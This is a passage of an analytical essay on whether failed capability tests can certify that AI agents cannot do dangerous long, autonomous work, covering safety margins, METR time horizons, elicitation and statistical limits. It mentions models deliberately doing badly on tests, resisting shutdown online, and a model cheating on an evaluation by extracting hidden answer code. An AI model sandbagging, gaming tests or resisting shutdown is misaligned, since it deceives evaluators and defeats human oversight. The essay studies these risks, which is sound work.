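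More testing mostly strengthens the third premise, which is usually the strongest already. Barrett and colleagues judged that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked top-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found only weak evidence that loss-of-control scenarios were plausible, and attributed this to immature evaluation methods, not to low risk. A failed test is weak evidence that a system lacks an ability unless there is good reason to think that a capable system would have passed.

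### Safety margins

Defenders don't claim that testers find a system's exact limit. They set an alarm below the dangerous level, and treat the system as incapable only while it stays below the alarm. Clymer and colleagues suggest giving the system easier versions of the dangerous task, so that testers can see how far away it is. The distance has to cover measurement error, better elicitation by other people, and whatever progress happens before the next test. For time horizons, this gives:

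alarm level = dangerous level / (measurement error × elicitation gain × growth before the next test)

Suppose the dangerous time horizon is a working month, or 160 hours. Allow a factor of two for measurement error and another factor of two for elicitation. If time horizons double every four months and the next test is in six months, growth adds a factor of about 2.8. The alarm threshold should then be about 14 hours, less than a tenth of the dangerous level.

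Companies have written similar margins into their policies. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines critical levels as the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm, and uses lower "alert thresholds" to catch models that might reach a critical level before the next assessment. Google says its tests must be conservative because outsiders may try much harder than its own testers to bring out a capability. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect other groups to put in significantly more effort than Google does.

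The lower of the two AI research thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. To rule this out, Anthropic considered it enough to show that a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. It planned to reconsider after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of improvements in elicitation. If it couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed it. Anthropic replaced this policy with a comprehensive rewrite in February 2026.

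The most detailed example concerns autonomy itself. In November 2025, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. It then projected the time horizon that OpenAI's models might reach by April 2026, using a value near the top of the plausible range and allowing for the possibility that OpenAI had been using similar models internally for 60 days. The projection was 13 hours 25 minutes, and METR used 20 hours as a conservative bound. It judged that even 20 hours was too low for an agent to speed up AI research tenfold or survive on the internet against people trying to shut it down.

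METR's conclusion excluded sudden breakthroughs. It also relied on assurances from OpenAI that METR hadn't verified, including one that OpenAI had shared every technique it knew of that would drastically improve performance. In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon was already close to METR's projection for April, with the upper end of the interval far above the 20-hour bound. The projection covered only OpenAI's models, so this doesn't refute it, but it suggests that a margin based on one developer's past progress may be too small for the industry.

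Inability arguments work best for systems far below the dangerous level. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* says that confidence in an inability argument should fall as scores approach the threshold. In August 2024, the institute's *Safety cases at AISI* said that capability tests were sufficient for certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, because existing models were too weak to pose them.

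### A system that can't repair its mistakes

Adding repairs to the earlier example of a 500-step job shows both the strength of the argument and how it can fail. Suppose that 500 steps make up a day's work, and that the system makes a mistake on 1% of them. It notices and repairs a share *r* of its mistakes, and any unrepaired mistake ruins the job. If mistakes are independent, its chance of finishing a job of *n* steps is:

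success = (1 − 0.01 × (1 − *r*))ⁿ

| Share of mistakes repaired | Success on a day's work | Success on a 20-day job |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.7% | practically zero |
| 50% | 8% | practically zero |
| 90% | 61% | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 99.3% | 97% | 50% |

Suppose testers plant mistakes in day-long jobs and find that a system repairs half of them. If the dangerous capability is finishing a 20-day job half the time, the system is far from it, because a dangerous system would need to repair 99.3% of its mistakes. The testers might set the alarm at a 90% repair rate. A system at that level leaves 10 mistakes in 100 unrepaired, while a dangerous one leaves fewer than one. By testing a single skill on day-long jobs, the testers appear to have ruled out a month of independent work. They would need a lower alarm level if one success in many attempts were enough to cause harm, since someone running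 a thousand copies of a system at the 90% level would have about a 4% chance of at least one success.

The conclusion would be wrong if the system made very few mistakes. A system that made only 7 in 100,000 steps would finish the 20-day job half the time without repairing any. Developers work hard to make their models more accurate, so a new model might become dangerous this way while its repair score stayed at 50%. The testers should have measured the rate of unrepaired mistakes, which falls if a system either makes fewer mistakes or repairs more of them.

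Tools could also supply the missing skill. Suppose that a scaffold saves a copy of the work each evening, a separate program checks it, and the system repeats any day that went wrong. With an 8% chance of success on each attempt, the system would need about 12 attempts on average to get a day's work right. A job that looked impossible would become feasible, though it would take an average of about 245 day-long runs instead of 20. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for AI providers, accept that risk assessments should include other software that might reasonably be combined with a model. If a person did the checking instead, the system would still be unable to do the job unaided, but this would no longer show that it was safe.

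Finally, the proxy might be harder than the real task. For example, testers might plant mistakes that silently corrupt data, whereas most mistakes in real work produce an error message. The system might then repair half of the planted mistakes and nearly all of the real ones. Benchmark designers usually prefer hard tasks because systems soon score near the maximum on easy ones. Testers trying to show inability should prefer tasks slightly easier than the real ones, because failure on those is much stronger evidence.

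### Limiting the certificate

Defenders can reply that these objections defeat only an overly broad certificate. Outside AI, engineers don't certify a machine for every possible use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a standard definition in which a safety case covers "a given application in a given operating environment", and adds that engineers maintain the case from early development until they retire the system. Clymer and colleagues likewise tie a safety case to a fixed period of use. They want regulators to reassess the system before extending that period, and auditors to revoke the certificate if new evidence undermines it.

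An auditor could therefore certify a claim between the class claim and the ceiling claim. The auditor would specify a kind of task, a budget, a set of permitted tools and an expiry date, and certify that *p*(*t*, *c*) is practically zero for every such task under all conditions that people could realistically arrange within those limits. In the example above, the certificate might exclude scaffolds that check and repeat each day's work. It would then be accurate, but useful only if the developer could stop people from building such scaffolds.

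This makes the certificate easier to defend by changing the kind of argument it rests on. Clymer and colleagues' inability arguments are supposed to hold even without restrictions. A certificate that is valid only while the developer limits the tools, prevents further training and watches for misuse depends partly on control, so the auditor has to examine those measures as well as the test scores. That may be reasonable for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, where the developer can withdraw it if the evidence changes. But as Goemans and colleagues point out, a developer can't effectively take an open-source system offline, because people can copy and redistribute it. An expiry date on the certificate wouldn't stop anyone from using such a system, so the auditor would have to defend something close to the ceiling claim.

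## The case that tests show only what a system can do

Barnett and Thiergart think no auditor could defend the ceiling claim with test results alone. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, and published two papers on AI evaluations in late 2024. One set out the assumptions that evaluations depend on, and the other covered what evaluations can and cannot establish.

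Their argument starts from the asymmetry between success, which shows at least some ability, and failure, which may be the testers' fault. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Let *m* be the chance that testers miss an ability the system has, and *f* the chance that a system without the ability passes anyway:

odds of ability after a pass = odds before × (1 − *m*) / *f*

odds of ability after a failure = odds before × *m* / (1 − *f*)

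Suppose that before the test, the odds that a system has the ability are even. Suppose also that a system with the ability fails the test 30% of the time (*m*), and a system without it passes 1% of the time (*f*). A pass makes the odds 70 to 1 that the system has the ability, but a failure makes them only about 3 to 1 that it doesn't. For a failure to give odds of 70 to 1 that the system lacks the ability, *m* would have to be about 1.4%.

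Barnett and Thiergart object, in effect, that nobody knows *m*. They see no principled way to tell whether testers have elicited a system's best performance, and cite a security benchmark on which the same model went from almost total failure to mostly succeeding when given a new scaffold. Running more tasks doesn't help much if the same bad scaffold lowers performance on all of them. Few researchers deny that failures are weaker evidence than successes, and the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also calls it particularly challenging to ensure that a capability is absent. Researchers disagree about how much weaker failures are as evidence, and whether testers can make them stronger.

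### What an evaluator has to assume

Barnett and Thiergart want developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations:

- **Threat modelling:** the testers have thought of every important way in which the system could cause harm.
- **Proxy tasks:** performance on the tests is a good guide to performance on the real task.
- **Elicitation:** the testers have brought out the abilities that matter.
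- **Forecasting**, if the claim covers future models: warning signs exist, testers can measure them, and they appear well before the dangerous ability does.

Defenders of inability arguments accept most of this list, but Barnett and Thiergart put the burden of proof on developers. They think developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions. If regulators rely on evaluations, they want development to halt when the tests reveal unacceptable danger or when a developer can't justify the assumptions.

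Barnett and Thiergart's point about elicitation is a problem for anyone who tests the necessary steps of a job separately. Language models can pick up a skill from instructions and examples in a task, which researchers call in-context learning. A system that narrowly fails every component test might therefore learn what it lacks while doing the whole job. Barnett and Thiergart raise this possibility but don't measure it. It matters more for long jobs, because a month of work contains far more to learn from than a day-long test.

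They also describe several ways for forecasts to fail. The gap between the warning sign and the dangerous ability may be shorter than the interval between tests. Or a third factor, such as a better training method, may produce both at once. A safety margin that allows for steady growth in time horizons doesn't cover that case.

### Why autonomy is harder to rule out than misuse

To rule out misuse, testers have to be better than attackers at getting dangerous work out of the system. This standard is demanding but clear, and testers can have advantages, such as versions of the model without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart think testers could meet it in principle, at least against amateurs, but say current evaluations don't. They also warn that testers lose this advantage if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

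A system acting for itself might use abilities that testers never brought out, or find a route to harm that they never considered. For example, a model trained on genomic data as well as text might notice biological threats that people miss. Further training can often bring out a hidden ability, but only if people have examples to train on, and they have none for a type of security flaw that nobody has discovered. Barnett and Thiergart add that a system might deliberately do badly on tests, and that a dangerous one could cause harm inside the company before anyone finished testing it.

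This worry is strongest for very capable systems. A system would need considerable planning skill to use its own abilities better than a team of experts can, and that skill should show up in long tasks unless the system hides it. The two kinds of risk also don't correspond neatly to autonomous and non-autonomous systems. A criminal who sets an agent to run a month-long fraud is misusing an autonomous system, and testers can again try to exceed a human rival's efforts.

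### What it means to say that a system can do something

Much of this case depends on what "can" means. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. A person who can recognise a forged Ming vase still has that ability in a dark room, where they can't use it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that has only learned to predict text. It may be unable to answer in the format that a psychological test requires, yet give a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one.

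In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin say that AI researchers usually take a model to be able to do something if it does it reliably under at least one set of conditions. In the notation used earlier, *p*(*t*, *c*) must be high for at least one *c*. The asymmetry between success and failure follows from this definition, because one suitable set of conditions is enough to establish the ability, but an auditor has to rule out every set to deny it.

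Harding and Sharadin think this definition is too generous, because a model can succeed reliably by coincidence. If a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the model's correct answer is no evidence that it can add. Memorised answers cause the same problem in real tests. So *f* isn't always close to zero, and Barnett and Thiergart go slightly too far when they treat every completed task as conclusive.

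Harding and Sharadin therefore add the condition that, in some circumstances, the model must reliably succeed *when it tries*. "Trying" here means only that attempting the task is the best explanation of the model's output. Testers can check whether a model is trying by changing the question. If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 but stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses their definition.

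On this account, testers should discard the results in which the model wasn't trying. If the system in the 600-task example refused 150 tasks, or stopped to ask for permission, only the other 450 failures would count as evidence that it lacks the ability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) supports the general point because its statistical model predicted performance better when it included a system's tendencies as well as its capabilities. But if a system hardly ever tries, few results remain to judge it by, and Harding and Sharadin advise caution about drawing conclusions.

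Other definitions give failures more weight. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability by a model's probability of success on a task within a computing budget, and treats success as statistically impossible below a tiny threshold. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines it as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items. Under these definitions, lacking a capability means failing consistently, so a single failure is not enough to establish it.

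| What "can do it" means | What 600 failures under one set of conditions imply |
|---|---|
| Succeeds reliably under some conditions | Little, until testers have tried many other conditions |
| Succeeds reliably under some conditions when it tries | The same, after testers discard the runs in which it didn't try |
| Succeeds under the conditions of a particular product | A lot, if the test conditions match the product's |
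| Has more than a tiny chance of success within a fixed budget | A lot about that budget, little about larger ones |
| Shows a stable pattern of success on similar tasks | That it almost certainly can't, under similar conditions |

An auditor should choose among these meanings by who controls the conditions, not by convenience. For a model that anyone can download, the meaning has to cover all realistic conditions. If the developer runs the model and limits it to a fixed set of tools, the ability that matters is what Harding and Sharadin call deployment-specific. In their example, a product with a perfect filter can't produce harmful outputs, although the model inside it still can.

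Some linguists doubt that the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models. People struggle with sentences nested several layers deep, usually because their working memory is thought to be limited. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that there is no reason to think more time or memory would change how current models handle such sentences. If that were true of every task, failures would be much stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability. But the argument concerns grammar and is hard to extend to agents, whose results on long tasks often depend on their tools and computing budget.

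### Bounds without proof

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer, 2025), published on MIRI's website, argues that bridge engineering is a poor guide to how much assurance to demand from AI developers. Engineers approve bridges without proving that they can't collapse. They state a maximum load, add a margin and accept a small remaining risk. But the worst bridge collapse won't kill a billion people, and a bridge can't interfere with its own inspection. Nuclear engineers do manage very serious risks, but they understand how a reactor works far better than anyone understands a large AI model.

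Even so, Collman and colleagues want developers to publish an estimate rather than proof: the probability of a catastrophe, even if it is a guess, including the chance that testers failed to anticipate or detect a dangerous ability. This brings them closer to the defenders of testing than their criticism suggests. Some evaluation researchers agree that no test can rule out what future techniques might achieve, but think that a probabilistic upper bound is feasible and enough for a decision.

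Testers can get such a bound by measuring how a system's score rises with spending on elicitation. Suppose its time horizon is 2 hours after testers spend $10,000, 3 hours after $100,000 and 4.5 hours after $1 million. Each tenfold increase in spending multiplies the horizon by 1.5, so at that rate $100 million would give about 10 hours. If the testers are 95% confident that the true multiplier is below 2.5, their upper bound for $100 million is about 28 hours. A regulator worried about month-long tasks could act on that figure without believing that nobody could ever exceed it. If real measurements were too erratic to extrapolate, that would be a reason for caution.

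The curve is limited because it covers only known elicitation methods. David Krueger, an AI researcher who rejects the claim that evaluations can be reliable and robust, points out that new methods arrive often and unpredictably. One example is chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its reasoning before answering. A curve drawn before its invention would not have included its effect. Krueger also expects systems that combine models with tools and other software to have abilities well beyond those predicted from testing a single model.

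METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how a bound can be published with its assumptions. METR included a table that set its key assumptions beside OpenAI's assurances about them. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an earlier "assurance checklist", introduced for GPT-5. METR also tested how its estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes would change under other choices. Dropping seven faulty tasks raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting cheating as success raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes. A hypothetical agent that matched the best agent on every task reached about 10 hours, or 15 and a half without the faulty tasks. All these figures were below METR's 20-hour bound.

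METR also disagrees with Barnett and Thiergart about whether tests overstate or understate real-world ability. Barnett and Thiergart warn that systems may perform much better in the real world than in tests. METR has generally found that they perform worse, because real work is messier than a benchmark, so it treats benchmark results as a rough upper bound on real-world ability. METR has evidence for its view, but that evidence comes mostly from ordinary use and is less informative about what someone could find by spending months looking for one harmful job that a system does well.

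### Whether the argument proves too much

Nobody seriously worries that GPT-2, a model from 2019, could run a company. It fails at far easier tasks, and years of experimenting by many people haven't brought out anything close to that ability. The claim that evaluations can't establish upper bounds, taken literally, applies to GPT-2 as much as to any current system, but an argument for it would be wrong to give no weight to this evidence of what GPT-2 can't do.

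Barnett and Thiergart are more careful than that. They write that a failed evaluation "does not on its own provide strong evidence" that the ability is missing, so failures can still count alongside other evidence. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), which is about whether language models have minds, sensibly proposes that a failure counts against an ability unless something else explains the failure better. For the 600 tasks, testers could look for broken tasks, refusals, missing tools and exhausted budgets. If they found none of these, inability would become the most likely explanation, though a sceptic could still object that the testers might not have thought of the right alternative.

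The sceptics' own proposals also rely on systems failing tests. Barnett and Thiergart admit they have no adequate replacement for evaluations. They recommend giving independent auditors the same access as the developer, improving security against thieves and the AI system itself, monitoring for signs that a system is pursuing goals its developers didn't intend, and funding research into AI risks and ways to reduce them. They also want conservative red lines, set well below the dangerous level, that would halt development when a model crosses them. But a developer may continue with a model that stays below the line, which makes sense only if low scores are some evidence of safety. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* similarly proposes combining capability tests with an examination of incidents inside AI companies and an assessment of whether a company's agents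 could get away with serious harm.

The sceptical argument proves too much if "every condition" includes unlimited further training. A network with random weights could then do anything that training might teach it, and "ability" would no longer distinguish one system from another. Harding and Sharadin avoid this by treating a retrained model as a new model. They add that if very little training is enough to produce a skill, the original model probably had it already, and they suggest measuring how hard a skill is to bring out by the amount of computing required. An auditor could limit the certificate accordingly, for instance by stating that the system still failed after further training that used 1% of the computing used for the original training.

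## The case for open-ended tasks over fixed batteries

Defenders and sceptics of inability arguments mostly disagree about how to interpret a failed test, but other researchers would rather change the test. A typical battery task has a clear goal, comes with all the necessary files, and ends with an automatic check. Someone who works alone for a month gets much less help and has to work out what the job requires, notice when a plan has stopped making sense, and decide when the result is good enough. On this view, testers should find out whether a system can do such work by assigning it some and having people judge the results.

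Defining a task clearly enough to test can remove a large part of the work. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a METR task in which a programmer has to improve a program for trade executions by writing custom code for graphics chips while keeping all its functions, which takes human programmers about eight hours. At a real company, the same job might start with a complaint that the overnight run is too slow. Somebody would then have to find the cause and decide whether specialised code was worth maintaining, and might discover that nobody needed the overnight run.

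Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that mechanical scoring favours clear-cut tasks over messy ones, even within computer science, and cites data from inside OpenAI and Google as evidence that models can only complete much shorter tasks in real work. METR has also found that AI agents perform substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it.

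### Time horizons as a compromise

METR's time-horizon method lies between a conventional battery and open-ended work. The tasks are fixed and a computer grades them, but the result is expressed as the time the work would take a human, which is closer to what an autonomy auditor wants to know than a percentage of correct answers.

To measure the length of a task, METR usually pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt it with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in 4, 6 and 9 hours and a fourth gives up, the task counts as a 6-hour task. When METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or the times that staff took while checking the task. METR thinks its figures are probably too high for an expert who already knows the project, because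 the contractors start with little context. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours.

Besides the 50% horizon, METR reports the task length at which its logistic curve, with slope *b*, crosses 80%. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, so:

80% horizon = 50% horizon × exp(−1.39 / *b*)

The same method gives the task length for any other success rate. For an imaginary model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours and a slope *b* of 0.8, the curve gives these lengths:

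| Predicted success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 99% | 2 minutes |
| 80% | 1 hour 46 minutes |
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 10% | 156 hours, or about a working month |
| 1% | 3,100 hours, or about a year and a half of work |

METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could change the result. An auditor who wants to certify inability has the same difficulty at the other end of the curve. This model would still complete one in ten month-long tasks, which are beyond the 50% horizon that people often treat as a limit. To find the point at which it almost never succeeds, the auditor would have to extend the curve far beyond any task METR has timed, and the curve might not keep its shape there.

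### What happened when METR changed the tasks

The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, used two existing collections of technical tasks, RE-Bench and HCAST, and 66 new short tasks. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the battery from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, often because a description was confusing, a scoring program had errors or a model could easily cheat. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. This made the estimates for strong models more precise. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and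 estimated the rest.

The revision also changed the results for existing models, even though the models themselves were the same. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR had switched testing software at the same time, but it attributes only a small share of the change to the switch. Most of the change came from the new mix of tasks and from random variation between runs. METR says the exercise showed how important it is to define which population of tasks a battery is supposed to represent.

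The estimated doubling time for horizons also fell, from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023 and from 109 days to 89 for models released since 2024. Horizons grow about sevenfold in a year if they double every 131 days, and about seventeenfold if they double every 89. An auditor who used the trend to decide when a certificate should expire would get very different answers from the same battery, depending on which models the trend included.

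Another source of error is the human time for each task, which METR treats as exactly known even when it comes from a couple of people or an informed guess. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) included this uncertainty in the calculation, which widened the intervals around models' horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that some professionals fail. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

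Time horizons are more useful for forecasting than for certification. If every estimate of how long the tasks take humans were twice the true value, the measured horizon would also double, but its growth rate wouldn't change. Forecasts of the trend would still hold, but certifying inability depends on how far the horizon is from a dangerous level.

Having so few long tasks is also a problem. *How to game the METR plot* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed every task in the 2-to-4-hour range, but that range contained only six tasks, most of them cybersecurity contests. The post suggests that this may explain the failures, since developers were cautious about cybersecurity in early 2025. If so, a model could have looked weak at long tasks in general because its developer had deliberately neglected one subject. The post also notes that HCAST publishes a description of each task, so a developer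 could train on similar contests and raise its model's time horizon, though that matters less for certifying that a model lacks an ability.

Automatic grading doesn't remove the need for judgement either. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such runs. Counting them as failures makes sense for measuring what the model achieved legitimately. But cheating on a task is poor evidence that the model couldn't have done it honestly, so an auditor looking for an upper bound should at least report the result with those runs counted as successes.

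### METR's November 2026 update

METR released its next update on 20 November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues measured public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. Newsroom America, summarizing reporting by MIT Technology Review, says the new suite includes more open-ended and far longer tasks than the old one.

The trend continued on tasks that a computer can check. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in a year. In January 2026, Cotra had predicted that the best model at the end of the year would have a horizon of about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours, which is about a working week. Progress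 was therefore near the top of the range that Cotra considered likely. A leading model would probably now pass some of the 600 week-long tasks in the imaginary battery, at least in its software domains.

The results on judgement were weaker. Besides asking models to design evaluations, METR had them score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people.

Reports on the evaluation-design task seem to conflict. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, yet Newsroom America also says that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal says that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. All three statements could be true if the bar is set lower than usefulness and a borderline result doesn't count as clearing it. In that case, models improved a good deal in a year but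 still produced no designs that METR's staff found useful.

To an auditor, "no useful evaluations" suggests a system far from success, while "borderline above the bar" suggests one that might succeed after the next update. Time horizons at least let testers estimate a rate of progress, which is hard to do with a few verbal grades. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

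The gap between the two kinds of work is probably due in part to training. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for succeeding, which is easiest when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Rewarding success is harder when it is poorly defined or takes months to become clear, as in choosing a research direction. Most fixed batteries also need answers that a computer can check, so they tend to test the work that models are easiest to train on. If training is the main reason for the gap, scores on a battery will often overstate how well a system handles loosely specified work.

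### Freelance projects and office work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025), the best-known test on realistic jobs, evaluates AI agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. An agent's score is the share of projects on which judges consider its work at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%.

An auditor who certified in October 2025 that AI agents could hardly ever do professional freelance work would have had good evidence, but only about the agents tested. The auditor would have had to repeat the test for each new model. A more realistic test can give a better picture of a system, but its result doesn't stay valid for longer.

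Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes how Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of its employees, not even the two models at the top of its Capabilities Index, which measures performance across many benchmarks.

Work inside an organisation may be harder for a model than a freelance project, because it depends more on context. A client usually gives a freelancer a written brief and the necessary files, while an employee relies on earlier conversations and knowledge of what colleagues need. METR makes the same distinction when it compares its tasks to the work of a new hire or outside contractor. Epoch AI's staff may also be stricter about their own work than an outsider would be.

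These results support the view that a battery can miss something important about long, independent work. They are less helpful for showing that a system is harmless. An inability argument needs tasks that are no harder than the dangerous job, and professional quality is often a higher standard than causing harm requires. A fraudster's website doesn't have to satisfy a demanding client, and a program that breaks into servers can be badly written as long as it works. Some dangerous jobs also have a clear test of success. A hacker, for example, can check automatically whether an attack has worked. A system could fail all of Epoch AI's tasks for lack of judgement and still be good at such jobs.

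A realistic job can also be easier than a benchmark task, because it leaves more room to choose a method. Suppose a system fails a task that asks it to earn money by writing software. If told only to earn money, it might try translation instead and do well. The best reason for a certifier to include open-ended work is that it lets the system succeed in ways the testers didn't think of, which a fixed task with one accepted solution often prevents.

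Even realistic work is a proxy, because testers can't release a system on the internet with instructions to resist being shut down. Freelance projects measure how well a system does freelance work, and someone still has to argue that this is evidence of how well it could resist shutdown.

### Grading without an answer key

Human judges make mistakes too, and these matter most when the true success rate is close to zero. If judges accept a share *s* of the good work and mistakenly accept a share *q* of the bad work, then:

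measured score = *s* × true success rate + *q* × (1 − true success rate)

If a system can't do any of the jobs but judges mistakenly accept 3% of its work, it would score 3%, which is higher than the best agent's score on the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. With the same judges, an auditor would struggle to distinguish a system that never succeeds from one that succeeds on one job in a hundred. Rejecting good work because it looks unusual is a more dangerous mistake for a certifier, because the judges will conclude that the system can't do a job it has done.

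Adding judges helps only if their mistakes are independent. If they are, a majority vote of three judges would cut a 3% error rate to about 0.3%. But an attractive report with a subtle flaw could easily fool all three, and extra judges also make each trial more expensive.

AI judges would be cheaper, but METR found that models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, which is a reason for caution. Judging a finished project is a different task, but it also requires assessing quality without an answer key. For now, developers who want to train on open-ended work face much the same obstacle, because they need a way to decide which attempts to reward. Once AI judges become reliable, evaluations will become cheaper and easier to train for.

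The main differences between the two kinds of test are as follows.

| | Fixed battery | Open-ended evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Limited, because tasks have clear goals and come with what the system needs | High for the type of work in the test, but dangerous jobs still need a harmless substitute |
| Number of trials | Often hundreds of tasks, with several runs of each | Usually far fewer for the same budget |
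| Cost | Expensive to build but fairly cheap to repeat. METR needs one to two weeks for about 1,000 runs | Expensive every time, because people have to judge each result |
| Repeatability | Good while the tasks and software stay the same | Poor if the work involves live websites or other people, better if testers keep the materials fixed |
| Grading | Mostly automatic, though people have to check for cheating | Human opinion, which depends on the judges and their standards |
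| Resistance to training on the test | Weak if the tasks are public or easy to imitate | Stronger while success is hard to check automatically |

### Open-ended tests are finite too

Making the work in each trial open-ended still leaves the number of trials limited, and usually reduces it. Timing one expert on each of the 600 one-week tasks would take 600 weeks. If a month-long job takes an expert four weeks, plus one week for preparation and grading, the same 600 weeks would cover 120 jobs, or ten in each of the 12 domains. If each job took half a year, plus four weeks for preparation and grading, 600 weeks would cover only 20 jobs, fewer than two per domain.

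A smaller number of realistic jobs can still be the better choice. Suppose a system would complete 30% of real month-long jobs. An estimate from 20 random jobs of this kind would typically be off by about 10 percentage points. A battery of 600 shorter tasks would have a sampling error of only about 2 points, but the tasks might be much easier or harder than the real work. If the system's success rate on such tasks differs from 30% by more than about 10 points, the 20 real jobs give the better estimate. Adding another 600 tasks to the battery would hardly help, because it would reduce only the sampling error, which is already the smaller of the two errors.

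Open-ended tasks compare less well with fixed batteries when the aim is to certify inability, because the certificate has to rule out rare successes. A system that completes one job in 20 would fail all 20 jobs more than a third of the time. At the same success rate, it would almost certainly complete some of the 600 battery tasks. A handful of realistic jobs is therefore a poor way to find out whether a system ever succeeds, even if it is a good way to find out how the system usually performs. Anyone who thinks that 600 failures can't establish an upper bound should be even less willing to accept 20, unless they have reason to think that each failure on a realistic job is much more informative.

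A month-long job leaves a detailed record of what the system tried, which testers can read to see why it failed. Suppose an agent runs an online shop for a month and loses money. If it kept forgetting which goods it had ordered, the failure suggests a weakness that would affect many other long jobs. If it got stuck on the first day because a payment service blocked its account, the testers learn very little about its ability to run a shop. They could fix the account and start again, or do that one step themselves and note that the system had help.

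Testers can also use a few realistic jobs to check a battery. They could spend 500 of the 600 expert weeks on short tasks, write down how many of 20 month-long jobs they expect the system to complete, and spend the other 100 weeks on those jobs. If the battery results suggest that the system will complete almost none and it completes five, the testers have good reason not to sign, even if they can't explain the difference. If it fails all 20, they can be somewhat more confident that the short tasks haven't badly understated its ability. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, called METR's move towards more creative evaluations a welcome change but said much more work was needed, according to Newsroom America.

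## How much a finite number of failed tasks can prove

Whether the tasks are short or open-ended, testers can run only so many of them, and a system with a small success rate may fail them all. One formula gives the highest rate that remains plausible. Suppose testers draw *n* tasks at random from some population of tasks, and the system would complete a share *p* of tasks from that population. The chance that it fails all *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

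upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n*, this limit is roughly 3/*n*. If the true success rate were above the limit, testers would see *n* straight failures less than 5% of the time. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the same limit and adds that the observed rate of zero is an estimate and doesn't prove the true rate is zero.

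For the 600 failures, 50 in each of 12 domains, the formula gives these limits:

| Claim | Calculation | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate over all 12 domains | 1 − 0.05^(1/600) | 0.5% |
| Success rate in one domain, chosen in advance | 1 − 0.05^(1/50) | 5.8% |
| Success rates in all 12 domains, with every limit holding at once | 1 − (0.05/12)^(1/50) | 10.4% |

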